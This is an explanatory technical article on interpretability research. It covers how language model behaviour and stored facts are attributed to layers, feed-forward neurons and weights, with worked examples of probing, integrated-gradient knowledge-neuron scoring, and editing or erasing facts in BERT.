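# Attributing language model behaviour to parameters and stored knowledge

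## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to a model's parameters?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Dublin". It acquires this answer in training, which adjusts its parameters (millions or billions of numbers) until it predicts the training text well. Parameter-level attribution means trying to identify which parameters, or groups of parameters, are responsible for a behaviour like this. The interest is partly practical, because engineers who knew where a fact was stored might be able to correct or delete it without retraining the whole model.

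Attributing the answer "Dublin" to a model's parameters means finding which parts of the finished model produce it. Finding which documents led the model to that answer is a separate task, called training data attribution.

Nearly all of a model's parameters help compute any one answer, so calling some of them "responsible" for it requires a comparison. Researchers ask how the probability of an answer such as "Dublin" would change if some part of the model were switched off or held different numbers. Most methods in this field differ in which part they change and what they replace it with.

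### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks, each of which computes a vector that the model adds to the one already there:

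x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

The running total is called the residual stream. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. At the last token of "The capital of Ireland is", it forms a weighted mix of vectors from that position and the earlier ones, including the position of "Ireland". The feed-forward layer (FFN in the formula, and MLP in many papers) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

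Because every block only adds to the stream, the final score for "Dublin" is a sum of contributions, one from each attention block, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues point to this sum as a basis for measuring how much each component contributes directly. However, transformers also rescale the vectors between blocks by an amount that depends on the input, so the measured contributions depend on how that step is handled. A layer's direct contribution also leaves out its indirect effect, since whatever the layer adds changes the input to every later layer.

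A parameter, or weight, is a number that the model learns in training and then uses unchanged for every input. An activation is a number that the model computes for one particular input. The matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks are made up of parameters, and the vectors that pass between them are made up of activations. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the feed-forward layer also applies the same weights at every position in a sentence.

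Feed-forward blocks matter here partly because they hold about two-thirds of the weights in each layer of the classic transformer design. The block expands a vector of width d to an inner width of 4d and then shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4d² weights each, or 8d² in all. The attention block has 4d² weights.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of these layers on which much later work rests. Leaving out small constant terms, they write the layer as

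FFN(h) = f(hKᵀ)V

where h is the incoming vector, K and V are the two weight matrices, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying out the matrices row by row gives a more telling form:

FFN(h) = f(h·k₁)v₁ + f(h·k₂)v₂ + f(h·k₃)v₃ + …

Each term is one neuron. Its key kᵢ is a row of K, and the product h·kᵢ is large when the incoming vector h points the same way as the key. Applying f to this product gives the neuron's activation. The neuron's value vᵢ is a row of V, which the layer adds to the output in proportion to the activation. The layer is like a lookup table in which a query that matches a key returns the stored value, except that many keys can match at once and to different degrees.

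Earlier work had partly anticipated this observation. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, with pointing out the resemblance, and Geva and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sukhbaatar and others that made a similar comparison. Unlike a feed-forward layer, the earlier "neural memory" networks pass the match strengths through softmax, which makes them add up to one.

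An invented example with two neurons and vectors of length two shows the arithmetic. Let f be ReLU, and let the weights be k₁ = (1, 1), v₁ = (0.5, 2), k₂ = (1, −3) and v₂ = (1, 0). Suppose this is the last layer, and the two numbers in the final vector are the scores for "London" and "Dublin", in that order.

| | "The capital of Ireland is" | "The capital of England is" |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector h | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
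| Activation of neuron 1 | f(3) = 3 | f(1) = 1 |
| Activation of neuron 2 | f(−1) = 0 | f(5) = 5 |
| Layer output | 3v₁ + 0v₂ = (1.5, 6) | 1v₁ + 5v₂ = (5.5, 2) |
| After adding h | (3.5, 7) | (7.5, 1) |
| Answer | Dublin | London |

With only these two words to choose from, softmax gives "Dublin" a probability of about 97% on the first prompt. Setting neuron 1's activation to zero, which is called ablation, returns the final vector to (2, 1). The probability of "Dublin" drops to about 27%, and the answer becomes "London". On the prompt about England, the same ablation leaves a final vector of (7, −1), and the answer does not change.

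The example also shows why identifying a neuron means identifying a set of weights. A neuron's activation depends on the prompt, but its key and value vectors are fixed. Setting the activation of neuron 1 to zero removes its contribution for a single run, whereas replacing v₁ with zeros removes it for every input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors and lists its activation as a separate object. In BERT-base, a Google model with vectors of 768 numbers, each neuron consists of 1,536 weights.

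Many newer models use a gated variant with three matrices, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* writes as

FFN(h) = [σ(hW_gate) ⊙ hW_up] W_down

where σ is again a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron then has two incoming vectors, and its activation is the product of two matches. The outgoing vector works as before, although the activation can now be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value. Most of the reasoning carries over, but "the key" of such a neuron is really a pair.

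The algebra so far holds for any feed-forward layer, trained or random. Finding out whether a trained model's keys respond to recognisable patterns takes experiments. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer, ran every sentence of the training set through the model, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each sampled neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. For example, one first-layer key was most active on text ending in the word "substitutes", and one last-layer key was most active on text about television shows. Because the students saw only the strongest triggers, the patterns describe each neuron only at its most active.

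The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix and checked whether the token that received the highest score was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggest that lower layers may work in a different vector space, so multiplying their values by the output matrix reveals little.

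A layer's output usually blends the contributions of hundreds of neurons, which makes finding one neuron per fact less likely. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron did match its layer, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

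Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, presenting the feed-forward layer as a module that matches keys and sums their values.

### Facts as triples, and prompts with a blank

To study where a model stores a fact, researchers first need a definition of a fact and a test for whether the model has it. They usually define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and test for it with a cloze prompt, a sentence that expresses the triple with the object left blank. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces the cloze format to Taylor in 1953.

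Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned this into a standard benchmark, LAMA. They took triples from sources such as Wikidata and wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. They then filled in the subject and had the model rank candidate words for the blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. Much of the early work used BERT, which learned to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence, while GPT-style models predict only what comes next. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, give the example "The capital of Ireland is ___", which suits both kinds of model because the blank comes at the end.

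It is also an easy case, because the answer is a single word and only one answer is correct. LAMA included only single-token objects, and Petroni and colleagues found that performance was very poor on some relations, particularly those in which a subject can have several valid objects.

A claim that a model "knows" a fact in this sense applies only to the sentence used to test it. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that a different template can produce a better or worse result for the same fact, and so treat their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. But scores can also overstate what a model knows. Later tests, which *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* reviews, showed that BERT could sometimes guess an answer from superficial cues in the wording, and that its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or a negation to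 the prompt. An attribution method that traces the probability of "Dublin" after one particular sentence to a handful of neurons may therefore have found the neurons for the fact, for the phrase "the capital of", or for a habit of naming famous cities.

### Three senses of "localised"

Researchers who claim to have found where a model stores a fact often mean different things. A survey preprint posted in August 2026 that has not been peer reviewed sorts these claims into three kinds. The distinction is useful, so we adopt it here.

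A fact may be localised in the sense that it is readable from a small set of activations. Evidence for this would come from probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations. Suppose a classifier saw only one layer's activations at a country's name, such as "Ireland", and could identify the capitals of countries that were not in its training data. The information would then be available at that layer, but it might be just as available elsewhere, and the experiment would not show that the model uses it.

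A place in the model may instead be causally active, meaning that intervening there changes the answer. In BERT-base, Dai and colleagues zeroed the activations of about four selected neurons per fact, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by 1.47%. This comparison is important because damage to a network can lower almost any score.

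Finally, a fact may be editable at a place, meaning that changing only the weights there changes the answer. An experimenter might alter one feed-forward layer until the model completes the prompt with "Cork", then check that it also completes "Ireland's capital city is" with "Cork" and still gives Paris as the capital of France. To show that the layer is special, the experimenter would have to find that edits of the same size work less well in other layers.

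For each kind of claim, a paper also needs to state how much of the model is involved. Attributing a behaviour to four of the 36,864 neurons in BERT-base is a much stronger claim than attributing it to one of the twelve layers, though a paper could describe either as "localised". The choice of unit also matters, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. This can happen when a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, which is known as superposition.

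The three senses can give different results even in the two-neuron example. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0 on the prompt about Ireland and 5 on the prompt about England, so a classifier given only that activation can distinguish the two prompts. Ablating the neuron on the Irish prompt changes nothing, because its activation there is already 0. But changing its key from (1, −3) to (1, 3) raises its activation on the Irish prompt to 5, which makes the final vector (8.5, 7) and switches the answer to "London". On the English prompt, the final vector after this edit is (2.5, 1), and the answer is still "London". The edit therefore passes the usual tests, even though neuron 2 contributed nothing to the original answer, "Dublin".

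## Which layers carry which kind of information?

Researchers looked for grammar inside language models before they looked for facts. Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next worked out the structure of the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which words referred to the same person. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, concluded that BERT's layers broadly go through similar steps in a similar order, and many researchers accepted this. Later experiments support parts of the conclusion, but the order depends heavily on how one measures it.

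### Reading labels from a frozen model

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, in which a classifier labels one or two spans of words in a sentence. They kept BERT's parameters fixed and gave the classifier only BERT's vectors for the tokens inside those spans, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT's processing.

They did this for eight tasks. The invented sentence "Joyce left Dublin because he wanted to write" can illustrate all of them:

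| Task | Span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "Dublin" | proper noun |
| Constituents | "wanted to write" | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "left", "Dublin" | verb and its object |
| Named entities | "Dublin" | place |
| Semantic roles | "left", "Joyce" | the one who leaves |
| Coreference | "Joyce", "he" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "left", "Joyce" | acted deliberately |
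| Relation classification | "Joyce", "Dublin" | thing and its origin |

To compare layers, the researchers used two measures. The first gives the classifier a mixture of all the layers. For token i and task τ, its input is

h(i,τ) = γ_τ · Σ s_τ(ℓ) · h(i,ℓ), summed over ℓ = 0, 1, …, L

Here h(i,ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, layer 0 is the token's vector before the first layer, and γ_τ is a scaling factor. The mixing weights s_τ(ℓ) come from a softmax, so they add up to one. Training adjusts them together with the classifier, and they belong to the probe rather than to BERT. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

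centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_τ(ℓ)

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of classifiers. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement over the previous classifier, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

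Invented scores for a four-layer model show how this works:

| Layers available | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, score | 60 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Task A, gain | | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Task B, score | 60 | 62 | 66 | 76 | 80 |
| Task B, gain | | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1×15 + 2×10 + 3×3 + 4×2) / 30, or about 1.7. For task B, it is (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×10 + 4×4) / 20, or 2.8.

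The two measures can differ. Suppose the classifier for task A, when given every layer, learns mixing weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 for layers 0 to 4. The centre of gravity is then 2.7, a full layer above the expected layer. Most of the improvement is available from the early layers, but the information is easiest for the classifier to use in the form it takes at layer 3.

### The order in BERT-large

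Tenney and colleagues focused on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The mixing weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated in a few layers, whereas information for semantic tasks was spread across most of the network. For relation classification and semantic proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform.

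The two measures gave different results. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a classifier can guess many examples from shallow cues in the early layers, and that harder examples need later layers.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" traces individual sentences through the model's layers. In one sentence, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", and at the lower layers the entity classifier labelled "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role classifier identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the entity label switched to organisation, meaning the team. A strict pipeline would settle the entity type first and never revise it. Averages over many sentences therefore hide cases in which later layers revise an early label. The timing alone does not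 show that the role information caused the switch.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar broad order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT. The mixing weights had several peaks and valleys, so no single layer held all the useful information for a task.

Tenney and colleagues wrote that failing to find a pattern by probing does not prove it is absent, and that finding one does not show how the model uses it.

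### How firm is the order?

The choice of test sentences can change the ranking. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the earlier measurements but disputed the explanation. They looked at context length, the distance between the first and last words that a label concerns. A named entity is often a short phrase, whereas a pronoun may be far from the person it refers to. If long distances need more layers, coreference could appear in later layers because of those distances rather than because it concerns meaning.

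They tested this on seven of the tasks with the 12-layer BERT-base. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included longer contexts. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of lengths, but a higher one when the researchers compared only long dependencies with short entities. By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, they could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

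The data ruled out most of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks, and many of the remaining 196 would require unusual collections of sentences. Even so, a ranking from one dataset cannot by itself show that BERT handles one kind of linguistic information before another.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, questioned the measures themselves. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order across the eight original tasks (r = 0.933). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319), and a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance with so few tasks.

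They also argued that the expected layer does not distinguish information that arrives late from information that is spread out. Suppose a task gains equally from all 24 layers. Its expected layer is 12.5, which looks much deeper than that of a task whose gains all come in the first few layers, even though the deep layers contribute no more to it than the shallow ones. In the original results, every task had its largest single gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit a pipeline no better than they fit an arrangement in which syntactic and semantic information run through the layers side by side, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

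Cumulative scores also sometimes fall when a classifier gains access to another layer, even though it has lost no information. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the extra layer adds distracting features, which lead the classifier to overfit. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the classifier learns, not just what BERT's vectors contain.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which can weight layers and token positions differently for each sentence. They ran it on BERT-base with ten other tasks and 20 random seeds. The probe relied mainly on lower layers for tasks about surface features, such as sentence length, but it could not separate syntactic from semantic tasks by layer. The rank correlation between layer and task type was only 0.134, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The preferred layer also changed from sentence to sentence and from seed to seed. The preferred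 token positions were more consistent. For tense, for example, the probe gave most weight to the verb. The test counts tense and the number of the subject as semantic, but a linguist might well call both grammatical, and misclassified tasks would make the two groups harder to separate.

### Information that is readable but unused

None of these probes tests whether BERT needs the information that they find. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and measuring the damage. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions that it relied on from BERT's vectors. For a single direction w, the cleaned vector is

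h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which has no component left along w. They repeated the training and removal until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Removing information about coarse parts of speech from BERT-base's final vectors cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while the random control left it at 89.65%. The starting accuracy is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. A probe could also identify the starting points of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always guessing the most common label. But removing that information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the study's six properties, probing accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage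 from removal.

The method cannot always isolate a property. To remove grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Even when removing a property from the final vectors does no harm, the model may have used that property in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries layer by layer, removal had the largest effect in the middle layers.

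When applied to single layers, the method gave results that partly disagreed with the pipeline account. With the word visible, a probe could read coarse parts of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where the model's accuracy fell by 40.99 points. The pipeline account would place this information in the early layers. With the word hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

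The lower layers may still use parts of speech despite the late peak. After the researchers removed the information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover much of it. Early removal may therefore do little harm because the rest of the network rebuilds what is missing. Even so, the layer where a probe reads a property best can be a poor guide to the layer where removing it matters.

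*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later made a similar point about whole models. It found that probing for syntax fails to explain how models perform on targeted tests of syntax.

### Tests on newer models

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) still described BERT as the model researchers had mainly studied in layer-by-layer attribution. Most current language models are GPT-style models (decoders), so the 2019 order may not carry over to them.

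In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, ranging from BERT to decoders with several billion parameters, in six languages. They tested whether linear classifiers could predict a word's identity, such as "walk", and its inflection, such as past tense, from each layer. The classifiers predicted word identity best from early layers, but could predict inflection throughout the network. The word identity result fits the idea that surface information is strongest in early layers, but inflection can't easily be assigned to one stage of processing because it is readable in every layer.

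In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, without training classifiers. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. At each layer, they measured the extent to which the two sentences in a pair had the same nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

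When Acevedo and colleagues kept the order of the tokens, sentences with matching syntax had similarity scores above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their similarity fell clearly only at the last layer. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models gave qualitatively similar results. Acevedo and colleagues say that they "partially confirm" the pipeline. In their data, meaning emerges later than syntax, but syntax does not fade when meaning emerges.

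They also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same syntax, and separately the vectors of translations with the same meaning, then removed each average from the original sentence using the projection formula above. Removing the meaning average barely changed syntactic similarity, while removing the syntax average changed semantic similarity more. The two kinds of information are therefore partly separable, though the evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where removing the average for the wrong syntactic pattern also had a strong effect in the version that preserved token order. The experiment measured similarity between vectors, so it does not show how much the model's predictions depend on either kind of information.

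### From layers to weights

These experiments attribute information to layers and to the vectors that pass between them, but not yet to weights. Because every block adds to the residual stream, a label that is readable after layer 8 may have been available since layer 3. Cumulative scoring partly corrects for this by counting only the improvement each layer brings. But the layer may have produced that improvement by rearranging existing information into a form that a small classifier can use. It is also unclear from the improvement whether the attention block or the feed-forward block was responsible, and in each layer of BERT-large these two blocks together contain about 12.6 million weights.

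A probe can identify "Ireland" as a proper noun from the word and its context, which are both in the input. "Dublin" appears nowhere in "The capital of Ireland is", so the model has to supply it from its parameters. When Dai and colleagues looked for such facts in BERT's individual feed-forward neurons, most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers.

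## How are the neurons behind a single fact found?

Dai and colleagues looked for the few feed-forward neurons, out of the 36,864 in BERT-base, that help the model complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". They called these knowledge neurons. Their method scores every neuron on one prompt and keeps the highest scorers. It then repeats this with other wordings of the fact and checks which neurons recur.

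Dai and colleagues scored neuron activations only at the blank, where BERT predicts the missing word. Their method therefore cannot find a neuron that affects the prediction through its activation at the word "Ireland", which is where ROME, a later editing method, intervenes.

### Scoring one neuron

The simplest score is the neuron's activation, but some neurons are highly active on almost any prompt. Another option is the gradient, which measures how quickly the probability of "Dublin" rises as the neuron's activation increases slightly. The gradient is misleading when the probability is already high. At 97%, the probability has little room to rise, so even a neuron that contributed most of it has a small gradient.

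Dai and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. As *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) explains, the method starts from an uninformative input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one, adding up the gradients along the way. Dai and colleagues applied this to a neuron's activation, which they moved from zero to its usual value. If that value is a, the score is

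Attr = a · ∫ P′(αa) dα, integrated from α = 0 to α = 1

Here P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets the neuron's activation to x, and P′(x) is the gradient at that point. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (a/20) · [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

The invented two-neuron model from the first section can show how this works. On the prompt about Ireland, neuron 1 has an activation of 3. With its activation set to x instead, the final vector is (2 + 0.5x, 1 + 2x), so the score for "Dublin" exceeds the score for "London" by 1.5x − 1. Softmax turns that difference into a probability:

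| Activation x | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Dublin" | 0.269 | 0.531 | 0.777 | 0.915 | 0.971 |
| Gradient | 0.295 | 0.374 | 0.260 | 0.117 | 0.043 |

With four steps, the score is 0.75 × (0.374 + 0.260 + 0.117 + 0.043), or about 0.59. With 20 steps it is 0.68, and the exact integral is 0.70. Multiplying the final gradient by the activation gives only 0.13. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0 on this prompt, so its score is 0.

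### What the score measures

The exact score has a simple meaning. Let g(α) = P(αa), the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its usual activation. By the chain rule, g′(α) = a · P′(αa), which is the expression inside the integral once the factor a moves inside. Integrating a derivative gives the difference between the end points:

Attr = g(1) − g(0) = P(a) − P(0)

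The score in the published formula is therefore the probability of the correct answer with the neuron intact, minus the probability with that neuron ablated. For neuron 1 this is 0.971 − 0.269 = 0.702. The 20 steps approximate this number, which an experimenter could get exactly by running the model twice, without gradients.

This holds because the formula changes one neuron and leaves the others alone. The running time that Dai and colleagues report suggests that their software may instead scale all 3,072 neurons in a layer together. Finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Treating each neuron separately would take 9 × 36,864 × 20 gradient calculations, or about 6.6 million. That would be roughly half a million per second, which is implausibly fast for the graphics processors they used. Scaling a layer's neurons together yields the gradients for the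 whole layer in one calculation, so the same job takes only 9 × 12 × 20 = 2,160 calculations.

Scaling the whole layer would bring the method closer to ordinary integrated gradients, which, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sets out, move all the features of an input from the baseline at once. The score for neuron i would then be

Attr(i) = a(i) · ∫ ∂P(αa(1), αa(2), …, αa(n)) / ∂a(i) dα

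These scores add up to the effect of ablating the entire layer. Each score is one neuron's share of that total, and it may no longer match the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

The difference is large when neurons are redundant. Suppose the invented model has a second copy of neuron 1, with the same activation of 3. The probability of "Dublin" is then 0.9997. Ablating one copy lowers it only to 0.971 because the other remains, but ablating both lowers it to 0.269. Under the published formula, each copy scores only 0.03, which would make both look unimportant. If the whole layer is scaled, they split the joint effect equally and score about 0.37 each, even though the model can do without either one alone. Scaling the whole layer would also make scores from different layers harder to compare, since each would be a share of a different total.

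*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) reviews a third method, conductance. Conductance moves the model's input from the baseline to the real prompt, lets the activations change as they normally would, and measures how much of the effect passes through each neuron. All three methods use integrated gradients, but they can rank the same neurons differently.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

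For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. Because the cut-off depends on the top score, some neurons will pass even when the model does not know the fact, as long as at least one neuron has a positive effect on the correct answer.

Some of these neurons may respond to the wording of the prompt rather than to the fact. To filter them out, Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons that passed on most of them, initially more than 70%. With nine prompts, they would keep a neuron that passed on eight and drop one that passed only on the five containing "the capital of".

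The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". Dropping relations with fewer than four templates left 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates each. Filling in these templates for 27,738 facts produced 253,448 prompts.

The method found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% requirement for each relation, in steps of five percentage points, until the average was between two and five. The result therefore does not show that BERT needs about four neurons to express a fact.

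The filter may also keep neurons that are not specific to the fact. Every prompt for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) mentions Ireland and has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that simply makes "Dublin" more likely could pass the filter on all of them, even if it has nothing to do with capitals.

### Tests on BERT-base

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation in place of its attribution score. Besides the zeroing test described earlier, they doubled the activations of the selected neurons and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

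| | Attribution score | Activation only |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change after setting activations to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The attribution score picks out neurons that are much more specific to a single fact. Two facts with the same relation still share more than one neuron on average, so some of the selected neurons probably have more to do with the relation, such as "capital of", than with any one country.

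The changes in probability are relative. A fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, which often leaves the correct answer as the most probable one. If the software follows the published formula, the zeroing test is also partly circular, because the method selects neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Neurons chosen this way should do better on that test than neurons chosen by activation. The doubling test is more informative because the score never uses activations above their usual value.

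An open-source reimplementation called *knowledge neurons* gives broadly similar results for both tests on a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. There, suppressing the neurons had a slightly larger effect on supposedly unrelated facts. The developer suspects that some of the prompts used for those facts expressed the same fact as the original.

Dai and colleagues also tested the knowledge neurons on sentences from the web. For each fact, they collected up to ten texts containing both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and up to ten containing only the subject, with random words hidden. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on the first group, 0.019 on the second and −0.018 on randomly chosen prompts. For neurons selected by activation, the averages were almost the same in all three groups (2.472, 2.312 and 2.244).

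This shows that the neurons respond to text outside the original templates, but not what they respond to. The first group is the only one in which the hidden word is always the right answer, so a neuron for the word "Dublin" could produce the same pattern as a neuron for Ireland's capital.

Activations on individual sentences offer some evidence that the relation matters. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the method found two neurons, 2141 in layer 9 and 1122 in layer 10. Their average activation was 5.77 on a sentence describing Dublin as Ireland's capital and largest city, but only 1.27 on one describing it as perhaps the country's most iconic destination. Both sentences mention Dublin and Ireland. Dai and colleagues show only the highest and lowest examples for a few facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later disputed that such neurons amount to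 stored knowledge.

The method also doesn't show what activates these neurons. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. It proposes a way to find each kind and reports that its scoring method outperformed seven others on three measures. A search that finds only value neurons can miss earlier steps in producing the answer.

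### Rewriting and erasing facts

To test whether they could change a fact permanently, Dai and colleagues altered the neurons' outgoing weights. They first discarded any knowledge neuron that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation had in common, to limit the damage to those facts. For each remaining neuron they replaced the value vector v with

v − t + 8t′

where t is BERT's embedding (its vector for a word) of the old answer and t′ is its embedding of the new one. To change Ireland's capital to Cork, for example, they would subtract the vector for "Dublin" and add eight times the vector for "Cork". Whenever the neuron is active, its output should then favour "Cork".

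They tried this on ten known facts from each relation, choosing a new answer of the same type at random. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the intended new answer came first in 34.4%. Making the same change to an equal number of random neurons altered 4.7% of answers and never made the intended answer come first.

The choice of neurons therefore matters, although the model still gave the old answer more than half the time. In another 14% of cases, it gave neither the old answer nor the intended one. Dai and colleagues describe the effect on other facts as small, and suggest that editing more neurons would raise the success rate. They did not report a separate score for rephrased prompts, so it is unclear how well the successful edits generalised.

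In the second trial, they attempted to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its knowledge neurons and set their value vectors to zero, which changes 15,360 weights. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely words.

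| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The edits mainly damaged the intended relation in all four cases, but "erasing" overstates the effect. After the edit, BERT still predicted citizenship with a perplexity of 38.3, far better than it had predicted occupations before any edit. For occupation and place of birth, perplexity was so high before the edit that BERT cannot have known many of the answers with confidence. Dai and colleagues give no comparison with random neurons for this trial, and they present both trials as a proof of concept.

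### Neurons shared across languages

A model that can name Ireland's capital in both English and Chinese might use the same neurons for both, or it might have learned the fact twice. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for shared neurons in two multilingual models, mBERT and the GPT-style mGPT. They found a fact's knowledge neurons in each language and kept those that appeared in both sets. Because scores differed widely between languages, they set a separate threshold for each language.

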